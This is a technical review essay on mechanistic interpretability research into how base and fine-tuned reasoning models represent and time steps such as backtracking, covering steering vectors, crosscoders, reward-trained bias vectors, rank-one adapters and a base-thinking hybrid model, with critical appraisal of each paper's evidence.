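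The paper's wording shifted in this direction too. An earlier version, listed by a machine-learning workshop, is titled *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*, and its abstract omits the base-model result. The later version includes that result and replaces "mechanisms" with "representations", which is the better word because a mechanism for backtracking would have to produce backtracking. It still says that base models may have latent reasoning capabilities that fine-tuning extracts, which goes further than the experiment supports. Its stated limitations are more careful, describing the work as an existence proof for representations related to reasoning.

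### Other model families

Ward and colleagues studied one pair of 8-billion-parameter models and say that their finding needs testing in other models. No one appears to have repeated the four-way comparison exactly in another model family. The closest experiments use Qwen models, and their results differ on what a base model does when steered.

Slightly earlier, *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took reasoning traces from the distilled Qwen-1.5B model, cut them off just before a "wait", and had the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B continue them. The base model reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with 0.6% when it worked on the MATH500 problems by itself. The distilled model almost always reflects.

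This supports the idea that context was part of the problem in Ward's experiment. Vocabulary can matter too. In Zhu and colleagues' main example of unprompted reflection, the base model starts a numbered step with "Reconsider", which a count of "wait" and "hmm" would miss. The 18.6% is harder to interpret, because a base model continues text in the style it is given. To know whether it picked good moments, we'd need its rate at points where the thinking model carried on without a "wait".

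Zhu and colleagues then built a reflection vector. They averaged activations at the token just before "wait" and subtracted the average at matching tokens, mostly full stops and the like, that no reflection followed within 100 tokens. Their steering rule differs from plain addition:

h' = h + αv(h · v)

With a vector of length 1 and α = 0.5, an activation with a component of 2 along v ends up with 3, and one with −2 ends up with −3. The rule amplifies whatever the model already has in that direction, so the size and sign of each push depend on the model's own state. (If h · v has the same sign nearly everywhere, the difference from ordinary steering is smaller.) On MATH-500, this helped base models considerably, and by much more than making them continue by appending "wait" to short answers:

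| Base model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 27.5% | 1,515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | "wait" appended | 29.6% | 3,993 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | vector | 36.9% | 1,836 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 44.8% | 1,294 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "wait" appended | 46.0% | 3,986 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | vector | 56.8% | 2,671 |

The gains don't carry over to everything. On GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, the 7B model fell from 16.2% to 14.8%.

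The two experiments measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Ward's negative one. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy and length for the steered base models, while Ward and colleagues report how often the model wrote two words. A vector could improve answers by making a base model work more carefully or finish properly, without any backtracking. The model families also differ. Gandhi and colleagues had found that, before any RL, a small Qwen base model backtracked and verified more than a comparable Llama, so a vector may have more of this behavior to bring out in a Qwen base model.

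Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, agree with Ward about the base model and seem to disagree about where the direction comes from. They trained crosscoders on three Qwen models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and their distilled versions. To see which model a feature belongs to, they compared the length of its direction in each:

R = length in the distilled model / length in the base model

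normalized norm = R / (1 + R)

A value of 0.5 means that both models share the feature equally, and values near 1 mean that it exists almost only in the distilled model. Most features sat near 0.5. The features most specific to the distilled models included self-reflection and checking computations. When Baek and Tegmark steered a base model with features that seemed related to reasoning, it didn't correct itself more. They concluded that the base model's version of these features probably represents just the token "wait".

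They also deleted features that were active on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". This lowered the scores of those words in the distilled models and barely changed them in the base models. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because they deleted only features with a normalized norm above 0.5, which by definition are larger in the distilled model.

Both papers can be right because they examined different moments. Baek and Tegmark selected reasoning features by their activity at the word "Wait" itself, while Ward's vector comes from about ten tokens earlier. A shared representation could arise early and feed into features that distillation created close to the output, which is roughly what Ward and colleagues mean by repurposing. Results from Troitskii and colleagues on the Llama pair fit this explanation. In their crosscoder, some features were shared, but a substantial number belonged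 to the distilled model alone, particularly among those that make "wait" less likely.

The abstract of *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also describes supervised fine-tuning as repurposing features shared with the base model. It reports that steering base models with selected features improved performance by 3.46%. This gain is modest and reflects general performance, not a specific test of backtracking.

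### Uncertainty and verification

Ward and colleagues derived a direction from a base model's activations that produces backtracking in a thinking model. None of these other behaviors has this kind of direct evidence. Venhoff and colleagues had a working vector for uncertainty, but they computed it from thinking models.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the number game Countdown and traced how it checks its answers. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, was enough to stop the checking. They found similar components in the base model, which shows that some of the machinery for verification was there before training. It doesn't show that the base model had a steering direction for verification or used these components to check anything.

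Uncertainty is the more interesting case because Ward and colleagues looked for this meaning and couldn't confirm it. In *ReflCtrl*, activations along a reflection direction predicted whether a thinking model's answer was correct, which suggests that reflection depends on an internal estimate of correctness. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues used steering to test this connection in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026). They stopped three 32-billion-parameter thinking models at points where each had just proposed an answer, appended a sentence asking for its confidence from 0 to 9, and took the difference between the mean activations for high and low ratings.

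Adding this confidence vector right after a proposed answer lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or similar by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. A second vector, separating final answers from answers the model went on to question, controlled backtracking just as well but hardly changed the stated confidence. In the layers that mattered, the two vectors were almost at right angles, with an average similarity of 0.03. So a model can have two distinct directions that lead to backtracking, only one of which works through something like doubt.

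It is therefore plausible that Ward's direction represents uncertainty, but only plausible, since Cheng and colleagues steered only thinking models. One of those models, the distilled Qwen-32B, shows the same puzzle as Ward's probe. Steering it along the confidence direction strongly changed its behavior, yet without steering, its position along that direction did not correlate with whether it settled on an answer. The correlations were 0.49 and 0.64 in the other two models, which had RL training. A direct test would collect confidence ratings from base Llama on the same traces, compute the vector in base Llama, and add it to the distilled model.

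## 2025: small interventions that work without a thinking model's guidance

Ward and colleagues added a vector to base Llama and found that it didn't write "Wait" more often, while Zhu and colleagues made base Qwen models more accurate with a different vector. Both groups computed their vectors from text written by a thinking model. The alternative is to let the base model attempt problems and adjust the vector until more of its answers are right. This finds the vector by trial and error, as in RL training, without a thinking model.

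### One vector per layer, trained by reward

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector for every layer of a model and added it to the residual stream at the end of that layer:

h' = h + s

Each layer has its own vector s, which is the same at every token of every problem. A constant that a network adds whatever the input is called a bias. The model's original weights stay frozen. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 entries in its residual stream, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or about 0.0016% of the model's size.

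The vectors start at zero. The model writes N solutions to each problem, and a solution earns a reward of 1 if it contains the right answer in a box and 0 otherwise. The score aᵢ of solution i follows DeepSeek's rule without the division by the standard deviation, so it is just the reward minus the average reward for that problem. The update then moves the vectors in the direction

average over i of aᵢ × (gradient of log p(solution i) with respect to the vectors)

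Base Llama got only 1.08% of grade-school problems right at the start, so it needed many attempts per problem. If every attempt had that same chance of success, 16 attempts would all fail 84% of the time, leaving nothing to learn from. The 128 attempts that Sinii and colleagues used would all fail 25% of the time.

They ran this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (which has extra mathematical pretraining), Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They call all four base models, although the last has been through instruction training. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from MATH, a set of competition problems. For comparison, they trained all the weights of each model by the same RL method. In this table each model trained and took its test on the same dataset, and the last column treats the fully trained model as the target:

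| Model | Test | Untrained | Vectors only | All weights | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 80% |
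| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 92% |

In the 116% case, training all the weights led to a lower score than training a few vectors, even though it gives a model far more freedom, so the full training went badly in some way. Sinii and colleagues suggest that updating fewer numbers protects against overfitting, and they acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings. If other full runs fell short too, the percentages overstate how close the vectors come to what full training can achieve.

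The vectors seem to have learned something general about answering mathematics questions, and little that was specific to hard ones. Vectors trained only on GSM8K brought base Llama to 22.8% on MATH, slightly more than vectors trained on MATH itself. For the other three models, training the vectors on MATH instead of GSM8K added just 2 to 3 points to their MATH scores. By contrast, base Llama scored 16.9% on MATH after full training on GSM8K and 27.4% after full training on MATH.

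### How much of the gain is format

Qwen2.5-1.5B can surely solve more than 0.6% of grade-school problems. Sinii and colleagues sampled its answers at random from its predicted probabilities and counted only boxed answers, which a base model won't necessarily produce. On MATH, they measured 1.5% for this model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured 15.6% in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, and Zhu and colleagues measured 27.5%.

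A low starting score makes the gap look larger and easier to close. If the model could really solve 60% of GSM8K when format didn't matter, the vectors' score of 73.8%, against the full model's 78.9%, would represent a recovery of 73% of the gap instead of 94%. That is still most of the gap, but the gain that could come from reasoning would shrink from 73 percentage points to 14.

The same group's follow-up gives a better idea of the size of this problem. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector at one layer at a time, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, both with random sampling and with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. The average scores for the Qwen model are:

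| Intervention | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 38.7% |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 42.6% |
| All weights trained | 43.8% | 46.0% |

With sampling, full training added 29.5 points. Greedy decoding without training added 10.5. In the Llama model, full training added 14.7 points and greedy decoding alone added 9.8. A good part of what RL did for these models was therefore to make them pick their most likely continuation, which greedy decoding does without training.

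### From the first word to the middle layers

In the first paper, Sinii and colleagues tried to interpret the vectors with the logit lens. For each layer, they collected the 50 tokens whose output directions were closest to the vector by cosine similarity, then had OpenAI's o3 model sort them into themes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K, the vector at layer 2 pointed toward programming terms and the names of people and places. At layer 17 the tokens included "correctness", "precision" and "confirmation", and at layer 30 they included "because", "therefore" and "however". Sinii and colleagues took this to mean that the model checks its steps in the middle layers and links its statements near the end.

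That claim is too strong. At layer 2, the logit lens skips nearly all of the model's layers, a weakness the paper acknowledges only in general terms. A language model asked to find themes in 50 tokens also tends to find some, and the paper has no comparison with random vectors. The layer-30 result is the most believable because little processing remains after that layer.

The follow-up tested the effects directly. A vector at the last layer can only raise or lower the scores of output tokens, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B it mainly raised "To", almost entirely at the first token of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. Presumably an answer that starts with "To" continues as "To solve this problem, we first..." and leads into a worked solution.

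With greedy decoding for both, that one word closes about half of the gap to full training, so a gap recovery of 50% may be weak evidence about reasoning. In the Llama model, the favored word was "Step" and the effect was weaker. With greedy decoding, though, the word worked better than the vector, which also affects tokens after the first.

The vector had more effects one layer earlier, and Sinii and colleagues traced them by inserting it at different points inside the final layer. Besides its attention heads, a transformer layer has an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. In the Qwen model, over half of the vector's gain remained when it bypassed attention and went straight into the MLP. The rest came through one attention head, by a route that doesn't depend on where the head attends. The vector still made "To" more likely, but it also replaced words such as "solution"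 with "calculations" (possibly keeping the model from ending early) and made line breaks and Python comment markers more likely.

The best results came from vectors added at the middle layers, 14 to 16 in the Qwen model, and they remain unexplained. These vectors do more than indirectly make the model write "To". At the end of the network, the average shift caused by the last-layer vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 to the shifts caused by vectors at other layers, while those shifts had similarities of 0.75 or more to one another. If a constant vector does improve the reasoning itself, it most likely does so at the middle layers.

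The vectors also transfer between related models, but they work better from a base model to its instruction-tuned version than in the other direction. Base-model vectors gave the instruction-tuned model 55% to 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors, while instruction-tuned vectors gave the base model 28% to 38% of the gain it got from its own. Ward and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry, in which a vector derived from the base model worked in the fine-tuned model but neither model's vector worked in the base model.

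### Rank-one adapters

A constant vector pushes equally hard everywhere. The next simplest intervention pushes in a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the input. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by adding a small correction to a weight matrix W. At rank one, the correction consists of two trained vectors, a and b:

W'x = Wx + b(a · x)

The vector a detects a situation in the input, and the product a · x is a single number that sets how much of b the model adds to the output in response. With a = (1, −1), the input (3, 1) gives 2, so the model adds twice b. The input (2, 2) gives 0 and leaves the output unchanged, and (1, 3) gives −2, so the model subtracts twice b.

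Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, put such a pair on all seven weight matrices of each layer in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 448 pairs in total and less than 0.03% of the model's parameters. They trained the pairs to predict 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and fine-tuned a second copy of the whole model on the same traces. In numbers of correct answers, the results were:

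| Test | Questions | Before | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 7 | 15 | 18 | 73% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 417 | 455 | 461 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 97 | 115 | 117 | 90% |

This is the source of the "73–90%" in the abstract. One more correct answer on AIME would have moved the lower figure by 9 percentage points. The target is also modest, since 1,000 traces make a weaker thinking model than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples did. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B scores 72.6% on AIME 2024, and measured against that, the adapter's 50% would be a recovery of roughly 54%. (The comparison is loose, because the two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5-32B and the AIME problems here came without their figures.)

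The paper's abstract describes changes to "base model parameters", but the starting model was already instruction-tuned and solved 83% of MATH500 without the adapter. The result is evidence that a small change can turn a competent assistant into a long-form reasoner, but it is only indirect evidence about base models.

Because each a · x is one number per token, the researchers could see when each pair was active. One was active on "Wait" and the punctuation around it, another on single-letter variables, and a third on numbered positions in the names of molecules. A language model rated 22% of the pairs as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for the model's ordinary neurons. A sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 numbers together gave about 2,000 features, 62% of them clear by the same standard. Ma and colleagues' objection also applies here, since a feature that is active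 on "Wait" may detect only the word.

Steering with the learned directions was inconclusive. It had little effect until the strength exceeded 50 times normal, and then the model wrote "Wait" very often. Ward and colleagues saw something similar when they added plain noise to a thinking model, so the effect may not be due to these particular directions. During training, each direction was used alongside 447 others and at varying strength, so it won't necessarily do anything useful when added alone at full strength throughout.

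### Amplifying neurons after "wait"

Some researchers skip training altogether. Zhao and colleagues worked with individual MLP activations, the outputs of single neurons inside a layer. For each of 160 questions, they took a long, reflective, correct answer from a distilled Qwen-7B model and a short, unreflective, wrong answer from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. They ran both answers through the base model and looked for the neurons whose activations differed most. Nearly all of these neurons were in the last third of the layers, and more than half were in the final layer.

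The neuron with the largest difference was almost silent most of the time, in the base model as well as in the distilled one. It jumped at "wait" and then faded over the following tokens. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to this pattern. For Qwen2.5-7B it is

f(t) = 0.17 − 0.033 × log(t − 0.997)

where t is the number of tokens since "wait". They then multiplied the activations of 150 neurons by 1 + αf(t), with α = 4. Taking the natural logarithm, that multiplies an activation by about 2.4 at the first token, 1.4 at the tenth and 1.1 at the hundredth.

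The model also needs a "wait" to trigger this, but base models seldom write one, so a program adds it. When a sentence contains at least five digits, the program starts the next sentence with "wait", then doesn't intervene again for four sentences. The digit count is a rough sign of a calculation worth checking, but it doesn't show whether the calculation is right.

The comparison between timed and constant amplification is the useful part:

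| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, AMC23 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 45.0% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| "Wait" only | 66.0% | 40.0% | 64.0% | 57.5% |
| Constant amplification only | 69.2% | 45.0% | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| "Wait" and constant amplification | 66.4% | 47.5% | 62.6% | 47.5% |
| "Wait" and timed amplification | 72.0% | 57.5% | 76.0% | 65.0% |

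Inserting "wait" lowered accuracy in all four columns. Constant amplification didn't improve accuracy, while amplification that faded after each "wait" raised it in three columns and didn't lower it in the fourth. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the rise from 45.0% to 57.5% is a difference of five problems. On MATH500, the 2.8-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B could be chance, but the 8-point gain for the mathematical model is less likely to be.

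Zhao and colleagues also report that the share of Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 answers containing reflection rose from 10.2% to 49.4%. This is weak evidence that the model reflected more, because they counted answers containing phrases such as "wait", which their program had inserted. Inserting the word without changing any neuron's activation already gave 47.8%.

The trained vectors work as a constant push, so timing is not always essential. Those vectors were trained with reward and are added to the activations, whereas the other method multiplies hand-picked neurons. Multiplying a neuron that is near zero leaves it near zero, but adding a vector can activate it. The constant version of the neuron method may also have used a worse strength than the timed one.

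The forum post *Run-time Steering Can Surpass Post-Training* makes a stronger claim for the untrained approach, that adding directions from existing models at run time can beat the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Its cost comparison describes the result only as near R1's level and gives no score, so the claim needs an independent test before readers can rely on it.

### Where a constant vector's timing comes from

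A constant vector adds the same numbers at the first word of an answer, in the middle of an equation and right after a mistake, so it carries no information about when to do anything. If the steered model still takes the right steps at the right moments, that timing must come from the frozen weights.

Suppose the frozen network computes a doubt signal u at every token and writes "Wait" when u exceeds 5, but u never gets above 4, so the model never writes it. A vector that adds 3 to the signal makes the model write "Wait" wherever the original u was above 2. The vector effectively lowers the threshold, while u still determines where "Wait" appears. If u had nothing to do with mistakes, the model would write "Wait" in places unrelated to them, and accuracy would not improve.

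A similar effect occurs at the output even without a doubt signal. Adding a constant 3 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 20. This raises a probability of 10% to 69%, but it raises 0.001% only to 0.02%, so a token that unlikely still almost never appears. Sinii and colleagues point out that this is why even the last-layer vector acts so selectively.

Unlike the hybrids, these experiments help test whether a base model can time its own reasoning. The base model needs the vector first, but the trained constants are some of the best evidence that much of the timing is already in its weights.

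The strength of this evidence depends on whether the gains came from well-timed reasoning steps. Both papers by Sinii and colleagues measure accuracy, and neither counts how often the steered models backtrack or check their work. Starting an answer with "To" or putting the final answer in a box requires almost no timing. The fully trained models used for comparison may not have backtracked much either. They learned from mathematics problems with short answers (the Qwen model in the follow-up had a limit of 4,000 tokens), where a model can gain a lot by writing one clean solution. Recovering 90% of that gain is not the same as closing 90% of the gap to a model like R1. The missing experiment is to steer a model with a middle-layer vector, count the checks and reversals in its text, and test whether they follow errors more often than correct steps.

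Sinii and colleagues suspected that adding the same vector at every token limits performance, so they also trained rank-4 adapters, whose effect varies with the input. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised the share of the gap recovered from 88% to 98% on GSM8K and from 88% to 97% on MATH. For base Llama, it rose from 92% to 97% and from 80% to 88%. They write that the adapters always close the remaining gap, which is slightly overstated, since base Llama stayed 3 points short on MATH. Input-dependent timing could have added roughly this much at most on these tasks, and perhaps less, because the adapters also have several times as many trainable parameters.

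Their stronger conclusion, that the reasoning skills already exist in the base model, depends on their stated assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features that are already there. In the doubt example, the network computed u before steering but did nothing with it, and after steering it backtracks. Whether the vector amplified an existing skill or created a new one from an existing signal is partly a question of wording, and Ward and colleagues' "repurposing" would describe the change just as well.

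A vector trained by reward is also the product of training, though only a small amount. The training used thousands of problems with known answers, up to 128 attempts at each, and, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, about nine hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. The vector can still hold a fair amount of information. At two bytes per number, the 131,072 numbers for Llama take up about a quarter of a megabyte, as much as the text of a short novel. (The bias vector in the October 2025 hybrid is also a constant, but it was learned from a thinking model's traces.) A constant cannot hold a conditional rule. Training searched for the one shift per layer that would let the model earn more reward with the rules already in its weights, and nobody showed that the base model would have found that shift unaided.

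This is in tension with the idea that thinking models learn *when* to reason. If one fixed intervention is enough, then the base model already had most of what it needed to determine when and how to reason, and mainly lacked the tendency to do it. The two views are compatible if learning when to reason includes setting a threshold. In the doubt example, the base model already represented which moments were the most doubtful, and training set the threshold low enough for it to act on them.

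## October 2025: the first hybrid of a base model and a thinking model

A constant vector leaves the timing to the base model. To measure what a thinking model's timing adds, researchers have to let the thinking model switch vectors on and off, then compare the result with that of a constant vector. The October 2025 version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, which Venhoff and colleagues submitted on 8 October and had revised twice by the 22nd, includes both kinds of steering.

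In the hybrid, the base model writes every token. A bias vector steers it toward a thinking model's overall style, and about 15 category vectors each steer it toward one kind of reasoning step. A thinking model processes the same text, and its activations determine which category vector to use at each point. With QwQ-32B as the thinking model, the hybrid closed 91% of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models on MATH500. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pretraining and that later training teaches them when to use them.

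### Sorting sentences into categories

The hybrid needs a list of the kinds of reasoning step. In their June paper, the same researchers had GPT-4o label steps using six fixed categories. This time they wanted to derive the categories from the thinking model's activations, so they wouldn't have to guess them in advance.

They collected a thinking model's answers to 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many subjects, and split the text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. This gave 430,122 sentences, or about 36 per question. For each sentence they averaged the residual stream at one layer over all of its tokens, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages:

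z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the averaged activation of one sentence, and W_enc turns it into one score per feature. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, which gives z. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from the remaining scores. For example, if five features have scores of 0.2, 2.1, −0.4, 1.3 and 0.6 and k = 3, then z is (0, 2.1, 0, 1.3, 0.6), and the sentence belongs mainly to the second feature. Venhoff and colleagues used k = 3 because they assumed a sentence performs one kind of step, or at most three.

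This SAE uses the same equations as an ordinary one but has far fewer features. Galichin and colleagues gave theirs 65,536, while this one has between 5 and 50 to describe activations with at least 1,536 entries. With so few features, the network can't give every topic or phrase its own direction. It has to use them for the largest differences between sentences, so in effect it sorts the sentences into clusters. The hope is that these differences reflect each sentence's role in the reasoning. The loss doesn't ensure this, because it rewards capturing whatever varies most, which could also be the subject matter or the amount of notation.

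The published categories suggest that it is a bit of both. These five are from the list for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model that the researchers added for the 2026 version:

| Category | A sentence that strongly activates it |
|---|---|
| Stepwise Analysis | "Let's break down the question and explore Nagel's views on skeptical arguments:" |
| Listing Given Data | "The cash price of the motorcycle is $275." |
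| Performing Calculation Steps | "Now, perform the multiplication:" |
| Outline Headings | "- War and Security Studies:" |
| Issue Spotting | a sentence about whether a city can pursue a chef for damages |

The first four categories describe what a sentence does. "Issue Spotting", which means applying legal rules to facts, is also a function, but it comes up mostly in law questions. The list also includes both "Calculation Steps" and "Performing Calculation Steps", which are hard to tell apart.

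This model's ten categories don't include backtracking, checking a result or expressing doubt, and neither do those of the two smaller Open-Reasoner-Zero models. Some other models have categories that come closer, such as "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins" for QwQ-32B. But many of the listed "reasoning mechanisms" are ordinary parts of a worked solution. Few people doubted that a base model could restate the given data or multiply two numbers, so we learn less from steering it to do these things than we would from steering it to drop a failing approach.

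### Scoring the categories

Someone still had to choose a layer and a number of categories. Venhoff and colleagues tried six layers and ten sizes for each thinking model, which makes 60 versions per model. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a title and description for every category, after reading 100 sentences that activated it most and 100 random ones from the same cluster. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then helped to produce three scores:

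- Consistency is how well GPT-4.1-mini can tell from the description which sentences belong to the category.
- Completeness is its rating, from 0 to 10, of how well sentences fit the category they are in, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- Independence is the share of category pairs whose similarity it rates below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The consistency score is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted sentences that belong) with recall (the share of belonging sentences that it accepts):

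F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 10 sentences belong to a category, and GPT-4.1-mini accepts 12 sentences of which 9 belong, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is about 0.82.

The other two scores, independence and completeness, are more lenient than their names suggest. Fifteen categories form 105 pairs, so a single pair of duplicates lowers independence by less than one percentage point. Completeness measures how well sentences fit their categories, so it can stay high even when a kind of step has no category of its own. If backtracking is rare and the SAE assigns it to a broader category, only a few sentences will fit badly and the score will barely change.

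The researchers rescaled each of the three scores so that the worst version for a given model gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averaged them. The average is fine for choosing among the 60 versions, but it can't show whether any of them is good, because a range from 0.60 to 0.65 and a range from 0.20 to 0.90 both become 0 to 1. Larger dictionaries generally scored higher, so the researchers picked a size at which the improvement levels off. They give this size as 10 to 20 categories in one place and 15 to 25 in another.

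### Checks on the categories

In October, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had compared the language models' judgments with human ones, and they made the comparison for the 2026 version. On the three scores, human and model judgments agreed only moderately, at 0.45 to 0.52 on measures where 1 is perfect agreement. For well-defined categories, agreement rose to 0.80 on one measure and 0.92 on the other.

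To test the category titles that o4-mini wrote, a person also read the sentences in each of 15 categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and wrote their own titles without seeing o4-mini's. Eight titles matched, six matched partly and one disagreed. Where the titles differed, the person tended to name the subject matter and o4-mini the function. For example, the person titled one category "Calculate physical properties" and o4-mini titled it "Applying Known Formulas".

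The researchers prefer o4-mini's titles in such cases because those titles capture the reasoning function. But their prompt asked o4-mini to identify a cognitive function and keep the title as abstract as possible, so it would probably have given a functional title even to a cluster based on subject matter. The eight full matches are therefore better evidence than the total of 14.

An SAE starts from random numbers, and large ones often learn different features when retrained. To test whether theirs did, Venhoff and colleagues trained one SAE five times, paired up the features from every two runs and counted a pair as matching if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. On average 93.3% matched, compared with the roughly 30% they cite for large SAEs, and the mean similarity was 0.886.

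The 93.3% may be less reassuring than it looks, because the directions within a single SAE were also very similar, with cosine similarities consistently near 1.0. They report this elsewhere in their appendix as the reason they dropped cosine similarity as a measure of independence. If all the directions in a dictionary resemble one another, almost any pairing will pass a threshold of 0.7. To interpret the 93.3%, we'd need the similarity of the pairs that were not supposed to match.

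Both checks also used a 15-category SAE for a model that wasn't in the October study. The 2026 list for that model has ten categories from a different layer, so the checks support the general method more than any particular list.

Venhoff and colleagues expect that another clustering method, or a list of categories written by hand, would have worked about as well for steering. This is plausible, since the hybrid needs a useful set of vectors and doesn't use the category titles during generation. But it means that the hybrid's success can't confirm that these categories are the model's real units of reasoning.

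### Training the vectors

An SAE direction describes how sentences differ inside the thinking model. Adding it to a base model won't necessarily have any effect, so Venhoff and colleagues trained a separate vector in the base model for each category.

For each category, they took the sentences that activated it most, along with the text leading up to them. The vector goes into the base model's residual stream about 37% of the way through the layers, at layer 12 of 32 in Llama. Training adjusts it so that the thinking model's sentence becomes more probable and the base model's own continuation less so. (The October text has the training "maximize" the prediction loss on the thinking model's sentence, which must be a slip, since that would make the sentence less probable.)

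Suppose the text so far ends with "so the total is 42." The thinking model continues with "Let me add up the baskets again," while the base model would continue with "The answer is 42." Training on many such examples finds the one vector that best turns the base model's kind of continuation into the thinking model's.

The researchers trained the bias vector first, on a random sample of the thinking model's traces, regardless of category, to capture what the traces have in common, such as writing in the first person. They then froze it and kept it active while they trained the category vectors, so each category vector only had to learn what the bias vector had not captured.

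All the vectors converged in training, which Venhoff and colleagues take as a sign that base models contain directions that cause these behaviors. This evidence is weak, and the accuracy results are a better test, because convergence shows only that the thinking model's text became more probable.

They also say that, to their knowledge, no one had systematically found vectors that induce reasoning in the base model itself. Zhu and colleagues had already improved base Qwen models with a reflection vector, so the new part is the set of vectors for different reasoning steps.

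### How the hybrid writes a token

At each position, the hybrid goes through these steps:

1. The thinking model processes the question and the text so far.
2. The SAE converts the thinking model's current activation into feature scores, and the highest score determines the category.
3. The base model computes the next token several times with that category's vector, using different strengths and different windows. The window is the number of preceding tokens that also receive the vector.
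4. The thinking model scores the resulting candidates, and the program keeps the one with the lowest perplexity.

In the second step, the SAE works on single tokens although it was trained on sentence averages, so its choice of category may be noisy. The last step matters more for the interpretation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of m tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × sum of log p(token given the text before it))

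For one new token, this is 1/p. If the program computes it over the whole text instead, the candidates' order doesn't change, because the earlier tokens are the same for all of them. Either way, the program keeps the candidate with the highest probability under the thinking model.

Venhoff and colleagues included this step because the right steering strength varies from place to place, and steering too strongly produces text unlike anything the thinking model saw in training, which would make its guidance unreliable. But this also lets the thinking model influence what the hybrid writes, as well as when it takes each kind of reasoning step.

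For an invented example, suppose the text so far ends in "17 × 24 =" and three strengths give three different tokens:

| Strength | Candidate | Probability in the thinking model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 398 | 0.02 | 50 |
| medium | 408 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| high | Wait | 0.05 | 20 |

The program writes "408", which is correct. The base model gave the right product at only one of the three strengths, and the program used the thinking model's probabilities to select it. The timing was the same in all three cases, so the thinking model helped with *how* to do the calculation. Every candidate still comes from the steered base model, so if all three strengths had given 398, selecting among them could not have corrected the mistake.

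Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering must be activating reasoning already in the base model, because 15 vectors hold too little information to produce the right words for hundreds of different problems. That is true of the stored vectors, but the thinking model also supplies new information at every steered token, which weakens the argument.

A choice among 15 categories can carry up to log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, and a choice among, say, eight candidates can add up to 3 more. In a 1,000-token solution with 120 steered tokens, that is up to about 830 bits, while a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10. Nothing suggests that the thinking model encoded answers this way, but the number of vectors doesn't rule it out.

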